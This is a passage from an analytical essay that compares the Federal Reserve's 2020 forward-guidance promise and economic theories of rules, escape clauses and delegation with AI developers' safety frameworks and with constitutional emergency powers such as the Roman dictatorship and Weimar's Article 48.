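On September 16 the committee that sets interest rates turned this into a promise. It expected to keep its rate near zero until employment reached what it judged to be the maximum, and inflation reached 2% and was on track to rise moderately above that. Read literally, the promise set no limit on inflation while employment fell short. In December the committee added that it would keep buying at least $120 billion of bonds a month until it had made "substantial further progress" toward its goals. Officials also promised to give ample warning before slowing the purchases, and to finish them before raising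 rates.

Robert Kaplan of the Dallas Fed voted against the September promise because it left the committee too little flexibility. Neel Kashkari of the Minneapolis Fed also voted against it, but because he wanted a stronger commitment to low rates.

Then inflation rose before employment recovered, the reverse of what happened after 2015. The table uses the Fed's preferred inflation measure, excluding food and energy, and figures from Eggertsson and Kohn.

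| Time | Core inflation | Unemployment | Job openings per unemployed person | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–March 2021 | 1.6% | 6.1% | 0.88 | Near zero |
| Committee meeting, December 2021 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 1.6 | Near zero |
| March 2022 | 5.4% | 3.6% | About 2 | First increase |

Between 1993 and 2008, when inflation stayed close to 2%, job openings averaged 0.63 per unemployed person. By that measure the labor market was already tight in the spring of 2021, and Kaplan warned of this in May. The committee relied on unemployment and the share of people in work, and by those measures the labor market still looked weak. Inflation on the broader consumer price index peaked at 8.9% in June 2022.

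The September statement also had an escape clause that let the committee change course if risks emerged that threatened its goals, but the committee never used it. On December 15, 2021, the committee acknowledged that inflation had exceeded 2% for some time and repeated that rates would stay near zero until employment reached its maximum. It began raising rates the following March and then had to move fast, by 5.25 percentage points in 16 months, according to *Monetary Policy and the Fed's Framework Review* (Powell, 2025). Jerome Powell chaired the Fed throughout this period.

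Kydland and Prescott worried about policymakers breaking promises they ought to keep, but the Fed's officials made the opposite mistake and kept a promise for too long. Investors had apparently believed them. Pflueger finds that between January 2014 and March 2022, news of unexpectedly high inflation barely moved the interest rate on two-year government bonds, even though there were several large surprises in 2021. Once the Fed had begun raising its rate, an inflation surprise of 0.1 percentage points moved the two-year rate by almost as much. The Fed's commitment was credible, as the theory requires, and this kept borrowing cheap while prices were rising fast.

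### How much the promise mattered

Estimates of the damage differ widely. Bocola, Dovis and colleagues (2024), in *Bond Market Views of the Fed*, used bond prices to infer how strongly investors expected the Fed to react to inflation, and found that the expected reaction had weakened substantially. In their model, this change accounts for half of the rise in inflation. Cieślak (2025), in *Discussion of Bond Market Views of the Fed*, writes that this implies inflation would have peaked at 5% instead of 9% if the Fed had kept to its earlier behavior.

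Eggertsson and Kohn argue that the framework and the promise delayed the Fed's response, and that acting earlier would probably have "shaved something off" inflation. They do not estimate how much. But prices rose around the world as the pandemic disrupted supply and Russia invaded Ukraine. They also consider the delay short, given what officials knew.

The estimate of one-half probably overstates the promise's own effect, because it covers everything that made the Fed seem more tolerant of inflation, including officials' belief that high inflation would pass. As late as the end of 2021, the typical Fed official and the typical private forecaster both expected inflation to fall to about 2.5% in 2022. The promise made the delay longer, but a committee with full discretion and the same forecast might have waited too.

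The case is also weak evidence against rules in general. According to Clerc, standard formulas for setting interest rates implied increases from early 2021, and the Fed would have avoided the sustained inflation of 2022 and 2023 if it had followed them. Such a formula responds to inflation whether or not employment has recovered. The Fed's 2020 promise was narrower than that. Cieslak, McMahon and Pang (2024) observe that the Fed built it around a single dominant scenario, in which demand was weak and rates were stuck near zero, and then faced a different one.

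The promise also had benefits. Employ America (2025), an advocacy group, credits the emphasis on employment shortfalls with helping the economy recover rapidly from the 2020 recession. The commitment was meant to keep borrowing costs low, and the economy needed low borrowing costs for the first few months.

The Fed rewrote the framework on August 22, 2025. It dropped the plan to make up for low inflation with higher inflation later, removed the word "shortfalls", and stopped describing near-zero rates as a defining feature of the economy. Powell said that the emphasis on "an overly specific set of economic conditions" might have caused confusion. The new strategy is meant to work across a broad range of conditions.

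Powell's successor, Kevin Warsh, has gone further toward discretion. The Straits Times' *Warsh kicks off new Fed era with sweeping review* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the committee removed all guidance about its future actions from its policy statement. In September, after more than five years of above-target inflation, it raised rates. Warsh (2026), in *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*, described a commitment to "a monetary policy discipline, not to a decision". Warsh's test was whether officials were confident that underlying inflation was falling toward 2% clearly and fast enough. In Kaplow's terms this test is a standard, and the Fed itself decides whether it has met the test.

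### Wrong trigger, wrong response, distorted measurement

A rule can fail because its condition does not match the danger. The Fed made maximum employment a condition for raising rates when the danger was inflation, and it judged employment by measures that the pandemic had made unreliable. Developers can make the same mistake when they choose a test to indicate a danger. For example, models can now complete tasks of the length used in Anthropic's early tests, but they cannot do everything the company feared when it chose those tests.

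Even when a rule's condition is right, the action it requires may be wrong. When Fed officials wanted to raise rates, they first had to finish buying bonds. Eggertsson and Kohn find no sound economic reason for this order, since the Fed could have raised rates while winding down its purchases. Similarly, a developer might promise to delay releasing a dangerous model, then find that the main risk is theft of the model or its use inside the company. The delay would follow the rule without reducing that risk. It could even do harm if outsiders needed the model to find and fix the flaws that an attacker's model would exploit.

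A rule's failure is hardest to detect when people who fear the rule's consequence misread the evidence that would trigger it. Eggertsson and Kohn suspect something like this happened at the Fed, and compare it to packing for a day's walk with one forecast of rain and another of sun. Getting soaked is much worse than carrying a coat for nothing, so a sensible walker packs the coat even if the sunny forecast is more reliable. The 2020 framework led officials to see a shortfall in employment as much worse than an excess, so they may have given more weight to signs of a weak labor market than to the job openings that pointed the other way.

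Preparing for a risk is reasonable, but reporting that it has already happened is an error. The committee may have made such an error, since its statements did not mention "broader price pressures" until March 2022, at the meeting where it raised rates. But the evidence is thin. Private forecasters made much the same mistake even though they had no promise to protect, and Eggertsson and Kohn offer the idea only as a subject for further study.

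The pressure on an AI developer's staff is likely to be stronger. At OpenAI, a finding that a model has reached the Critical level can halt further development. Staff who dread that outcome can make it less likely without falsifying anything, by asking for one more test, ending the search for hidden abilities a little early, or treating an ambiguous result as a pass. A harsher consequence gives them more reason to do this, so a developer that makes its rule stricter on paper can also make it less likely to apply.

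### Whether amendment solves the problem

Amending a bad rule can be slow, which weakens the reply defenders of rules can make that such a rule need not last. The Federal Reserve reviews its framework every five years, and according to its *2025 Review*, the committee discussed the latest revision at five consecutive meetings before releasing it. The release came more than four years after the start of the inflation that exposed the framework's weakness.

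Formal procedure explains only part of the delay. The committee could have rewritten its September 2020 promise at any regular meeting, but it left the conditions unchanged for 15 months. After the September meeting, no member dissented until March 2022, and Eggertsson and Kohn suggest that members may have seen policy as locked in until the economy met those conditions. At the pace METR estimates for AI, a 15-month delay would leave a developer applying its rule to models that handle tasks about 18 times as long as at the start of the delay.

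A developer can avoid such delays by making its rules easy to change, but then the temptation to abandon them returns. Suppose the bank in the basic model promises zero inflation but may amend the promise after people have formed their expectations. It will amend the promise whenever it gains by doing so, and people will expect this. Inflation is then 2 and the loss is 12, the same as under discretion, even though the bank never technically breaks its promise.

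Frequent amendments also make it harder to tell whether anyone is following the rule. Flood and Isard point out that a society would struggle to check a central bank's compliance with a complicated rule that the bank kept revising to reflect new estimates. New evidence may have required some of Anthropic's frequent revisions in 2026, but an outsider who sees only the new text cannot easily tell whether a revision corrects a mistake or yields to pressure.

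A delay before amendments take effect, like the one Kydland and Prescott proposed, would prevent this abuse if it outlasted the temptation, which for a developer might last for months, until a rival's next release. The delay would also have to be short enough that the rule still fit the models the company was building. A year might meet both requirements in ordinary times, but no delay may meet both during a capability jump.

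## Escape clauses, delegation and limits on discretion

Amendments to a rule tend to come too late or too easily, so economists have looked for commitments that build in some flexibility from the start. A government can hand decisions to someone more cautious than itself, allow overrides that carry a penalty, tie rewards to results, or set a limit and let the decision-maker choose freely within it. The examples below use the same values as before, λ = 0.5, b = 1 and k = 4. Where an example involves an expected loss, shocks raise or lower output by 4.9. With shocks of that size, the expected loss is 20 under either a fixed rule or full discretion, and 16 under the ideal rule, which nobody can write.

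### Appointing someone more cautious

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed giving monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In the model, the banker puts a smaller weight λ on output. A banker with a λ of 0.2 and complete freedom would choose average inflation of 0.8, compared with 2 under ordinary discretion. But the banker offsets less of each shock, so five-sixths of it reaches output instead of two-thirds. The expected loss, measured with the public's λ of 0.5, is 17.6.

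The appointee should not care only about inflation. Someone who did would hold it at zero whatever happened, as the fixed rule does, and produce the same loss of 20. The best λ in this example is slightly above 0.2.

Delegating to a cautious official works only if the government can recognize caution before making the appointment and can't dismiss or overrule the official afterward. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group lacks that protection, because the company's leadership picks its members and can decide without it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's safety framework, has a stronger role. Under the July 2026 version of the framework, the officer and the chief executive jointly approve each risk report and make the final decision on any training or release plans that follow from it. But the officer is an employee without a fixed term, and a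 chief executive who wants to move faster would have reason to prefer a less cautious one.

### Allowing an override at a cost

A cautious appointee does too little when a shock is very large. Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) therefore lets the government overrule the central banker, but only at a fixed cost. Lohmann showed that the best cost lies between zero and infinity. With no cost, the government would overrule the banker all the time, which amounts to discretion, while an infinite cost would keep it from stepping in even during a catastrophe.

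A simplified version replaces the appointee with a promise of zero inflation, which people believe, so that expected inflation stays at zero. If the bank keeps the promise after a shock ε, its loss is (ε − 4)²/2. If it overrides the promise, its best choice of inflation is (4 − ε)/3, and its loss falls to (ε − 4)²/3. The gain from overriding is the difference:

(ε − 4)²/2 − (ε − 4)²/3 = (ε − 4)²/6

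If the penalty for an override is 24, the bank uses it only when (ε − 4)² is greater than 144, which means ε is below −8 or above 16.

| Cost of an override | Bank overrides if ε is below | Or if ε is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2.67 | 0 | 8 |
| 6 | −2 | 10 |
| 24 | −8 | 16 |
| 54 | −14 | 22 |

The two limits are unequal because the bank is tempted to seek extra output. Without that temptation (k = 0), it would gain ε²/6 from an override and, at a cost of 24, would override only for shocks larger than 12 in either direction. Temptation raises both limits by 4, to −8 and 16. In a recession with ε = −9, an untempted bank would gain only 13.5 by overriding, so it would keep to the rule. A tempted bank would gain 28.2, because the extra inflation also brings output it already wanted, so it would override. In a boom with ε = 14, an untempted bank would override to cool the economy, while a tempted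 bank would keep to the rule because it wants the extra output.

A single penalty for overrides therefore produces too many in the direction of temptation and too few in the other. A penalty of 42.7 for overrides that raise inflation and 10.7 for those that lower it would return the limits to −12 and 12. By the same reasoning, a safety framework should make relaxing a safeguard considerably harder than adding one.

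The penalty for overriding also has to grow with the temptation to override. When there is no shock (ε = 0), the gain from overriding is k²/6, or 2.67 here. If a capability jump convinced leaders that the next model would decide the race, and k tripled to 12, the gain would reach 24 even without a shock. A penalty that looked severe when the company adopted it would then no longer deter leaders from overriding.

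Assuming zero expected inflation makes the design look slightly better than it is. Suppose shocks of −9 and 9 each have a one-in-ten chance, and otherwise there is no shock. The bank overrides only for the −9 shock, and people who understand this expect inflation of about 0.45.

In Lohmann's full model, the central banker anticipates an override and concedes just enough to prevent it, so the government gets its way in extreme situations without ever incurring the penalty for an override. This is efficient for a central bank, but it would be awkward for an AI company whose override is supposed to alert outsiders. Safety staff who expect the chief executive to overrule them may soften their recommendation first, leaving no override to announce.

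New Zealand put a version of this design into its 1989 central bank law. The government could set aside the bank's inflation goal, but only through a public order that expired within a year, so ministers could not pressure the bank in secret and claim that its goal was unchanged.

### Tying rewards to results

Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, kept the central banker's discretion and changed the incentives. The banker pays a penalty t for each point of inflation, whatever the reason for it. The condition for the banker's best choice becomes

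2π + (π − πᵉ + ε − 4) + t = 0

With t = 4, the penalty exactly cancels the temptation. Expected inflation is zero, and the banker responds to a shock with inflation of −ε/3, as the ideal rule requires. The expected loss is 16, the lowest achievable in this model, and the government never has to verify the shock.

The design needs a result that people can measure soon after the decision, a good estimate of how strong the temptation is, and someone willing to impose the penalty. McCallum's objection that a contract merely moves the problem to its enforcer applies to the last requirement. New Zealand's 1989 law also let the government dismiss the central bank's governor for poor performance against an agreed inflation target. Inflation went slightly above the target range in the mid-1990s, and the governor, Don Brash, kept his job. That may have been the right decision for such a small miss,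 but it shows that someone still has to decide whether to impose a written penalty.

AI developers lack a good equivalent of the inflation rate. The harm that matters most may be zero for years and then enormous, and a reckless company could collect its bonuses until then. A company can instead reward nearer results, such as finishing a planned security project. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewriting of Anthropic's framework, expects this sort of incentive to drive work on the company's published safety goals, because missing one would be embarrassing, annoy the leadership and show up in performance reviews. These rewards can get safeguards built, but they do little to stop leaders from releasing a model with inadequate safeguards, since the leaders conduct the reviews.

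### Capping the choice

Override penalties and contracts are both harder to design when the decision-maker has information that nobody else can check. *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe, 2005) studies a central bank with private information about the economy. If an escape clause depends on the bank's own account of conditions, the bank has a reason to report whatever conditions allow more inflation. Society could discourage this by restricting the bank's future choices each time it used the clause, but those restrictions would also do harm. Under fairly general assumptions, the best arrangement is a cap on inflation, with complete freedom below it.

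In the running example, a cap of 1.6 works best. After a bad shock the bank would like inflation of about 3.2 but has to stop at 1.6. After a good shock it chooses roughly zero, and the cap makes no difference. The expected loss is 17.6, and outsiders only have to check whether inflation went above the cap. The stronger the temptation is relative to the value of the bank's private information, the lower the cap should be, and in severe cases the bank should have no discretion.

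| Design | Expected loss | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule or full discretion | 20 | Small surprises for the rule, weak temptation for discretion |
| Override costing 24 | 20 | A cost that the decision-maker cannot avoid |
| Cautious appointee, λ = 0.2 | 17.6 | Recognizable caution and protection from dismissal |
| Cap of 1.6 | 17.6 | A visible outcome |
| Penalty of 4 per point | 16 | A measurable result and a willing enforcer |

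The override does no better than the fixed rule here because shocks of 4.9 are never large enough to justify the loss of 24 from using it. It helps with rarer and larger shocks, which a capability jump might bring.

Of the four designs, the cap probably suits AI developers best. Much of the evidence on a model's dangers stays inside the company, but outsiders can often check whether a given protection is in place. The equivalent of an inflation cap is a minimum level of safeguards, above which leaders may be as careful as they like. Anthropic made one such promise in February 2026, when it committed to keeping its protections against its models helping with known types of chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they already were, while remaining free to change the details. Setting such a minimum for models that do not exist yet is difficult.

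### Whether delegation works in practice

Many countries have made their central banks more independent of politicians, so delegation has a longer record than the other designs. Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Germany and Switzerland had the most independent central banks and average inflation of about 3%. Spain, New Zealand and Italy had some of the least independent, and their inflation averaged between 7% and 9%. Growth was neither lower nor more volatile in countries with independent banks. The lower inflation fits the theory, but Rogoff's model also predicts that shocks will affect output more under a cautious banker, and the data showed no sign of this.

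A third factor could explain the correlation between central bank independence and low inflation. Posen (1993) argued in *Why Central Bank Independence Does Not Cause Low Inflation* that countries with a politically powerful financial sector get both, because banks and investors lobby for both. In *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?*, Campillo and Miron (1997) found that independence explained little once they controlled for factors such as openness to trade and past inflation.

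Legal independence can also differ from actual independence. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones, where how often the central bank's governor was replaced was a better guide to actual independence. For an AI company, this suggests looking at what happens to people who say no, as well as at the powers the governance documents give them.

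Later work has mostly strengthened the case for delegation. *Inflation and Central Bank Independence* (Klomp and de Haan, 2010) pooled 59 studies and found a real effect even after correcting for journals' preference for positive results. *More Effective than We Thought* (Garriga and Rodriguez, 2020) found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation across 118 developing countries from 1980 to 2013, most strongly in democracies.

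*When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) helps to explain the mixed results. It found that reforms lowered inflation most in countries with moderate checks on political leaders. Countries with strong checks already had reasonably good policy, so there was less to fix, while leaders facing weak checks could ignore the new law.

In *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed*, Drechsel (2024) studied what happens when central bank independence gives way. Using records of meetings and calls between US presidents and Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016, Drechsel took Richard Nixon's campaign for easier money before the 1972 election as a clear case of pressure and estimated the effects of similar episodes. Pressure raised prices strongly and persistently but brought no lasting gain in output, as Kydland and Prescott's argument predicts. The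 result depends heavily on one president, but it is harder to explain away than a comparison between countries.

### Three escape clauses for AI developers

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed that companies promise to stop building more capable models when their safeguards fell behind. It also included the first escape clause written for AI developers, in response to the worry that careful companies would stop while careless ones carried on. It suggested that, as a painful last resort, a developer could continue if it believed the risks from others' progress were unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe. It would also keep testing its models and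 working with governments on limits that applied to everyone, including itself.

In Lohmann's terms, this admission is the cost of overriding the rule. Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea, now thinks the wording relied too much on the evidence being clear. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its protections because it could no longer make a good case that its models posed little risk of helping with weapons. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company can spend a long time unable to show that its models are safe or to say honestly that they are an immediate danger, and METR's clause has no provision for that situation.

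OpenAI's April 2025 clause lets the company lower its requirements after a rival has developed or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, but only in the area of risk that the rival's model affects. The framework says "develop or release", whereas the accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only release. OpenAI must also stay more protective than the rival and share information that supports its claim to be so.

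OpenAI reasons that a careless rival raises the danger to the world whatever OpenAI does, which limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. This is persuasive for misuse, since an attacker who can already get help from one company's model gains less from a second. It is weaker for misalignment, because a rival's dangerous model does not reduce the risk that OpenAI's own model might act against OpenAI's wishes.

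The clause drew immediate criticism. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, as warning that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". He was speaking about AI companies' pursuit of more powerful systems in general. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, responded to the clause itself, taking it as a signal that nothing the company says about safety is "carved in stone", because competitive pressure governs its decisions.

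To avoid a race to the bottom, OpenAI required itself to stay more protective than the rival. This provides some protection, because two companies with the same clause could not keep undercutting each other. But both could lower their safeguards to just above those of a third company with no such rule. The requirement also assumes that OpenAI can compare its safeguards with a competitor's, but much of a competitor's security and monitoring is secret.

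*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), a review that is otherwise harsh about the company, calls the clause good. The reviewer also does not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its rivals, but prefers a public promise to silence and thinks the clause might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. In Lohmann's model, an override that is easy to use is a weakness. Here it may have some value, because a company that faces too high a penalty for admitting a problem may decide not to look for one.

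OpenAI may not need the clause to take rivals into account. It has its Safety Advisory Group consider the baseline risk from other companies' models as part of the group's ordinary judgment of whether safeguards are sufficient. None of the clause's conditions apply to that judgment, so leaders could give a rival's behavior some weight there without announcing that they had lowered a requirement.

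METR's and OpenAI's clauses release a company from a duty to hold back. Anthropic reversed that default in 2026, and the appendix on competitors in its policy lists the situations in which such a duty exists. Two of these can require delay, both involving models that meet the company's threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. In a third situation, where a competitor adopts a better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it but not necessarily a delay.

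The most likely situation in a close race is that several companies have similar models and at least one of them is careless. The appendix requires no delay in that case, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix does not cover. The first duty also applies only when Anthropic has clear evidence of its lead, but it ends as soon as the company no longer believes that lead is significant. That belief could change quickly during a capability jump, when companies know little about each other's unreleased models.

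Anthropic faces extra requirements when it relies on comparisons with rivals. If the argument that its own models add little to existing dangers plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. The company must also describe how its safeguards compare with competitors', what benefits it expects, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. This approval is the closest the trust comes to a veto, but it covers the report rather than the model. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, so its staff could have been using a model internally for some time before the trust considered the argument.

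| Clause | Who invokes it | Proof needed | Cost | Whether it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2023 | The developer | Its own belief that rivals pose unacceptable risks and that other remedies have failed | Telling staff, board and authorities that its work is unsafe | No end date |
| OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI's leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Rigorous confirmation of the rival's conduct, and a judgment that overall risk will not meaningfully rise | Public acknowledgment, and safeguards that remain stronger than the rival's | No end date |
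| Anthropic, 2026 | Nobody, since the duty to delay applies only in listed situations | Clear or strong evidence about competitors before the duty applies | Board and trust approval if comparison with rivals plays a major role | The duty itself lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |

None of the clauses makes an exception expire after a fixed time unless the developer justifies it again, and none gives an outside body the power to decide whether the conditions are met. Constitutions have often required one or both of these limits on emergency powers.

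The override model also assumes that a developer can escape the rule only by accepting the penalty for an override. A developer that can rewrite its framework will not accept a larger penalty for using an escape clause than it would face for amending the text. Karnofsky considered whether Anthropic should have kept its old policy until it had to invoke an exception. He leaned against it, partly because staff would have had to work under two incompatible plans. He also argued that if the company had declared an exception and nobody had been alarmed, other developers would have learned that they could drop such commitments once they became inconvenient. He thought that revising the policy openly and on principle would set a better example. The argument is reasonable, but a company that revises first never has to make the admission that METR wanted to require with an exception.

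Amending the threshold that triggers a clause can have the same effect as amending the clause itself. In July 2026 Anthropic specified that its threshold for automated AI research would not be met if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if AI tools were making that progress dramatically faster than it would be without them. The company explained that such a trend might continue without accelerating, and that the threshold had proved hard to define. The change also reduced the situations in which the appendix could require a delay.

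*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting its framework by August 2026, as its Astra model approached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that threshold.

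## What constitutions have learned from emergency powers

Lawyers and politicians designed escape clauses long before AI developers did. During a war or rebellion, a government may need to do things that the law normally forbids, but a leader who is allowed to set the law aside can use that power to silence opponents, stay in office or replace the constitution.

*The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) sets out the usual argument for leaving emergency powers broad. A constitution's drafters can't know the details of a mortal threat before it arrives, so any limit they set may rule out a measure the government turns out to need. Article 16 of the French constitution follows this reasoning. It lets the president take whatever measures the circumstances require, and originally it also let the president decide how long the emergency lasted. Charles de Gaulle invoked it in April 1961, when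 generals in Algeria attempted a coup. The coup collapsed within days, but de Gaulle kept the powers until the end of September.

*The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2016) reports that nine out of ten countries have emergency provisions in their constitutions. At least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014.

### Whether law can control an emergency

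The German jurist Carl Schmitt thought law could do very little in an emergency. *Political Theology* (1922) opens by defining the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception, a situation so extreme that the normal legal order no longer works. Schmitt argued that legal rules assume normal conditions, so no rule can settle when conditions have stopped being normal or what someone must then do. At most, he thought, a constitution can name who decides. Schmitt joined the Nazi Party in 1933, and many later writers on emergency powers have tried to answer him.

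Schmitt's argument is strong against any attempt to define emergencies precisely, for much the same reason that Hart's rule about vehicles in the park runs into doubtful cases. It is weaker against limits on who acts and for how long. A constitution can let one body declare an emergency and another respond to it, and can end the arrangement after six months, without predicting anything about the emergency.

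The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter built on limits of this kind in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), where he argued that democracies sometimes have to concentrate power to survive and proposed 11 conditions for doing so safely. He thought the people who will hold the power should not decide when it begins or ends. The government should provide for its end at the outset, adopt no permanent measures, answer afterward for everything it did, and restore the old arrangements as completely as possible. Some of the other conditions, such as using no more power than the crisis requires, depend on the judgment of the people they are meant to restrain.

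Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, would instead keep extreme measures illegal, because they may become part of ordinary government if the law makes room for them. Under this proposal, an official who thinks that only an unlawful act can prevent a catastrophe should commit it openly and then ask the public to judge. The public might approve through re-election, a pardon or a law granting immunity, or it might insist on prosecution. The official has to act without knowing how the public will respond, and Gross expects this uncertainty to discourage unlawful acts. The economists' override works similarly, except that its user knows the penalty in advance.

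In 1861, Abraham Lincoln suspended habeas corpus, the right to challenge detention in court, while Congress was away, and defended the decision when it returned in July. Approval after the fact is a weak check because a frightened public may approve almost anything, and an official who keeps the act secret never faces a judgment. Ackerman rejects relying on it and wants legislators to keep reauthorizing extraordinary powers while they are in use.

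In *The Executive Unbound* (2011), the legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule doubt that such legal limits matter much. They argue that legislators and judges know less than a president during a crisis, move more slowly and usually defer, so presidents are restrained mostly by elections and public opinion. A president also needs people to believe that the emergency is real, they say, and so has a reason to accept some limits voluntarily, for instance by appointing members of the other party or letting an independent commission investigate. Their argument fits the United States better than a country whose leader can jail the opposition and close newspapers, because elections and public opinion depend on freedoms that emergency powers often suspend. Legal limits can also help political opponents. With an expiry date, for example, everyone knows when to ask whether the powers are still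 necessary.

Ackerman's own proposal relies on expiry dates and votes. He had terrorism in mind. He expects the state to survive an attack, but he also expects politicians to exploit the panic and restrict liberty permanently. In The American Prospect, he suggested that a president should be able to act alone for only a week or two. A simple majority of both houses of Congress could then extend the emergency for two months. The next two-month extension would need 60%, the one after that 70%, and every later one 80%.

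After about six months, 21 of the 100 senators could therefore end the emergency by voting against it. Nobody would have to define when a crisis ends, but the government would have to persuade more and more of its opponents that the crisis was continuing. But a fifth of one chamber could also withdraw powers the country still needed. Ackerman considers another objection, that officials with a ready-made emergency procedure will start to use it for middling crises. He accepts the risk because he expects attacks to be too frequent for judges to manage with improvised law.

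### The Roman dictatorship

For about three centuries, the Roman Republic had a procedure for emergencies. Two consuls, elected each year, normally shared command. When a war or revolt required a single commander, the Senate advised the consuls to appoint a dictator, and one of them named another man to the post. The dictator outranked both consuls but served for six months at most, and Romans expected him to resign sooner if he finished the job. According to tradition, Cincinnatus left his farm in 458 BC, rescued a trapped army and resigned on the sixteenth day.

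Roman historians dated the first dictatorship to about 501 BC, and modern lists contain roughly 80 to 90 appointments by 202 BC. Many were for small tasks, such as holding elections while the consuls were away at war or hammering a nail into a temple wall to end a plague. Romans could hold a dictator to account after his term. Cicero tells of a tribune who charged the former dictator Lucius Manlius with adding a few days to his term. The surviving accounts of the early cases were written centuries later and are partly legend, but they record no dictator in this period who used the office to seize the state.

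The Romans then appointed no dictator for 120 years. From 121 BC the Senate handled emergencies with a decree urging the consuls to see that the state came to no harm. The decree was easier to use, but it gave new authority to officials already in power and had no end date.

Sulla revived the dictatorship in 82 BC after winning a civil war. Both consuls were dead, so a temporary official named him dictator under a special law. His term had no time limit, and he had the power to make laws and reorganize the state. He published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill, rewrote the constitution, and later resigned voluntarily. Julius Caesar was dictator for 11 days in 49 BC, to hold elections, and took the office again the next year. He received it for ten years in 46 BC and for life early in 44 BC. After his assassination that March, Mark Antony passed a law abolishing the office.

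Schmitt's *Dictatorship* (1921) distinguishes the dictator who suspends a constitution to defend it from the one who uses unlimited power to make a new one. The early Roman limits kept dictators in the first role, but they worked at a time when commanders led citizen armies on short campaigns. Sulla's soldiers, by contrast, were loyal to him personally and controlled the city, so the official who formally appointed him was in no position to refuse.

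### Article 48 of the Weimar constitution

Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution let the president take "necessary measures" when public order was seriously disturbed or endangered. He could use the army and suspend seven basic rights, including personal liberty and freedom of expression. The chancellor or a minister had to countersign his orders. The president had to inform the Reichstag, the elected parliament, at once and withdraw any measure it rejected. The article called for a law to settle the details, but the Reichstag never passed one.

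Friedrich Ebert, the first president of the Weimar Republic, used Article 48, the constitution's emergency clause, 136 times between 1919 and 1925 by the usual count. Many of these uses were against armed uprisings, but in the crisis of 1923 he also used it to issue economic decrees. The republic survived, and each measure remained an exception to ordinary lawmaking.

In July 1930, the Reichstag rejected Chancellor Heinrich Brüning's budget plan, and President Paul von Hindenburg enacted it by decree under Article 48. On July 18 the Reichstag voted to cancel the decree, as the constitution allowed. Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag the same day and soon issued a new version of the decree. In the election that September, the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107. The Social Democrats, who feared another election, then tolerated Brüning's decrees.

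| Year | Laws passed by the Reichstag | Emergency decrees | Days the Reichstag sat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 98 | 5 | 94 |
| 1931 | 34 | 44 | 42 |
| 1932 | 5 | 66 | 13 |

Historians' counts of the emergency decrees differ slightly, but within two years decrees had largely replaced legislation. Rossiter counted more than 250 uses of Article 48 over the life of the Weimar Republic. In July 1932 Chancellor Franz von Papen used it to remove the elected government of Prussia, the largest German state.

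Hitler became chancellor on January 30, 1933. On February 28, the day after a fire destroyed the Reichstag's chamber, President Hindenburg signed a decree under Article 48 that suspended all seven rights the article allowed him to suspend, "until further notice". It also let the national government take over the powers of the states. The police used it to arrest thousands of Communists and other opponents. On March 23 the Reichstag voted 444 to 94 to let Hitler's cabinet make laws by itself, including laws that departed from the constitution. None of the 81 elected Communists could vote, because they were in custody, in hiding or abroad. The February decree remained in force until 1945.

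The Reichstag could cancel decrees issued under Article 48, but the president could dissolve it for doing so. The powers also had no expiry date, so they stayed in place when a divided parliament could not agree to end them. Article 48 was not the only cause of the collapse. Germany was in a depression, parties hostile to democracy held a majority of seats from July 1932, and Hindenburg could have appointed Hitler without any emergency clause. A better clause might only have slowed Hitler down.

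West Germany's postwar constitution reflects this experience. Ackerman notes that even in a military emergency, it allows detention without a judicial hearing for only four days and forbids interference with the work of the Constitutional Court.

### The US National Emergencies Act

The United States shows what can happen when nobody enforces an emergency's expiry date. In the early 1970s, senators discovered that four declared emergencies were still in force, one of them from 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains that the act requires presidents to announce an emergency publicly and ends it after a year by default. The act does not define an emergency, and the powers a declaration unlocks are in many other laws.

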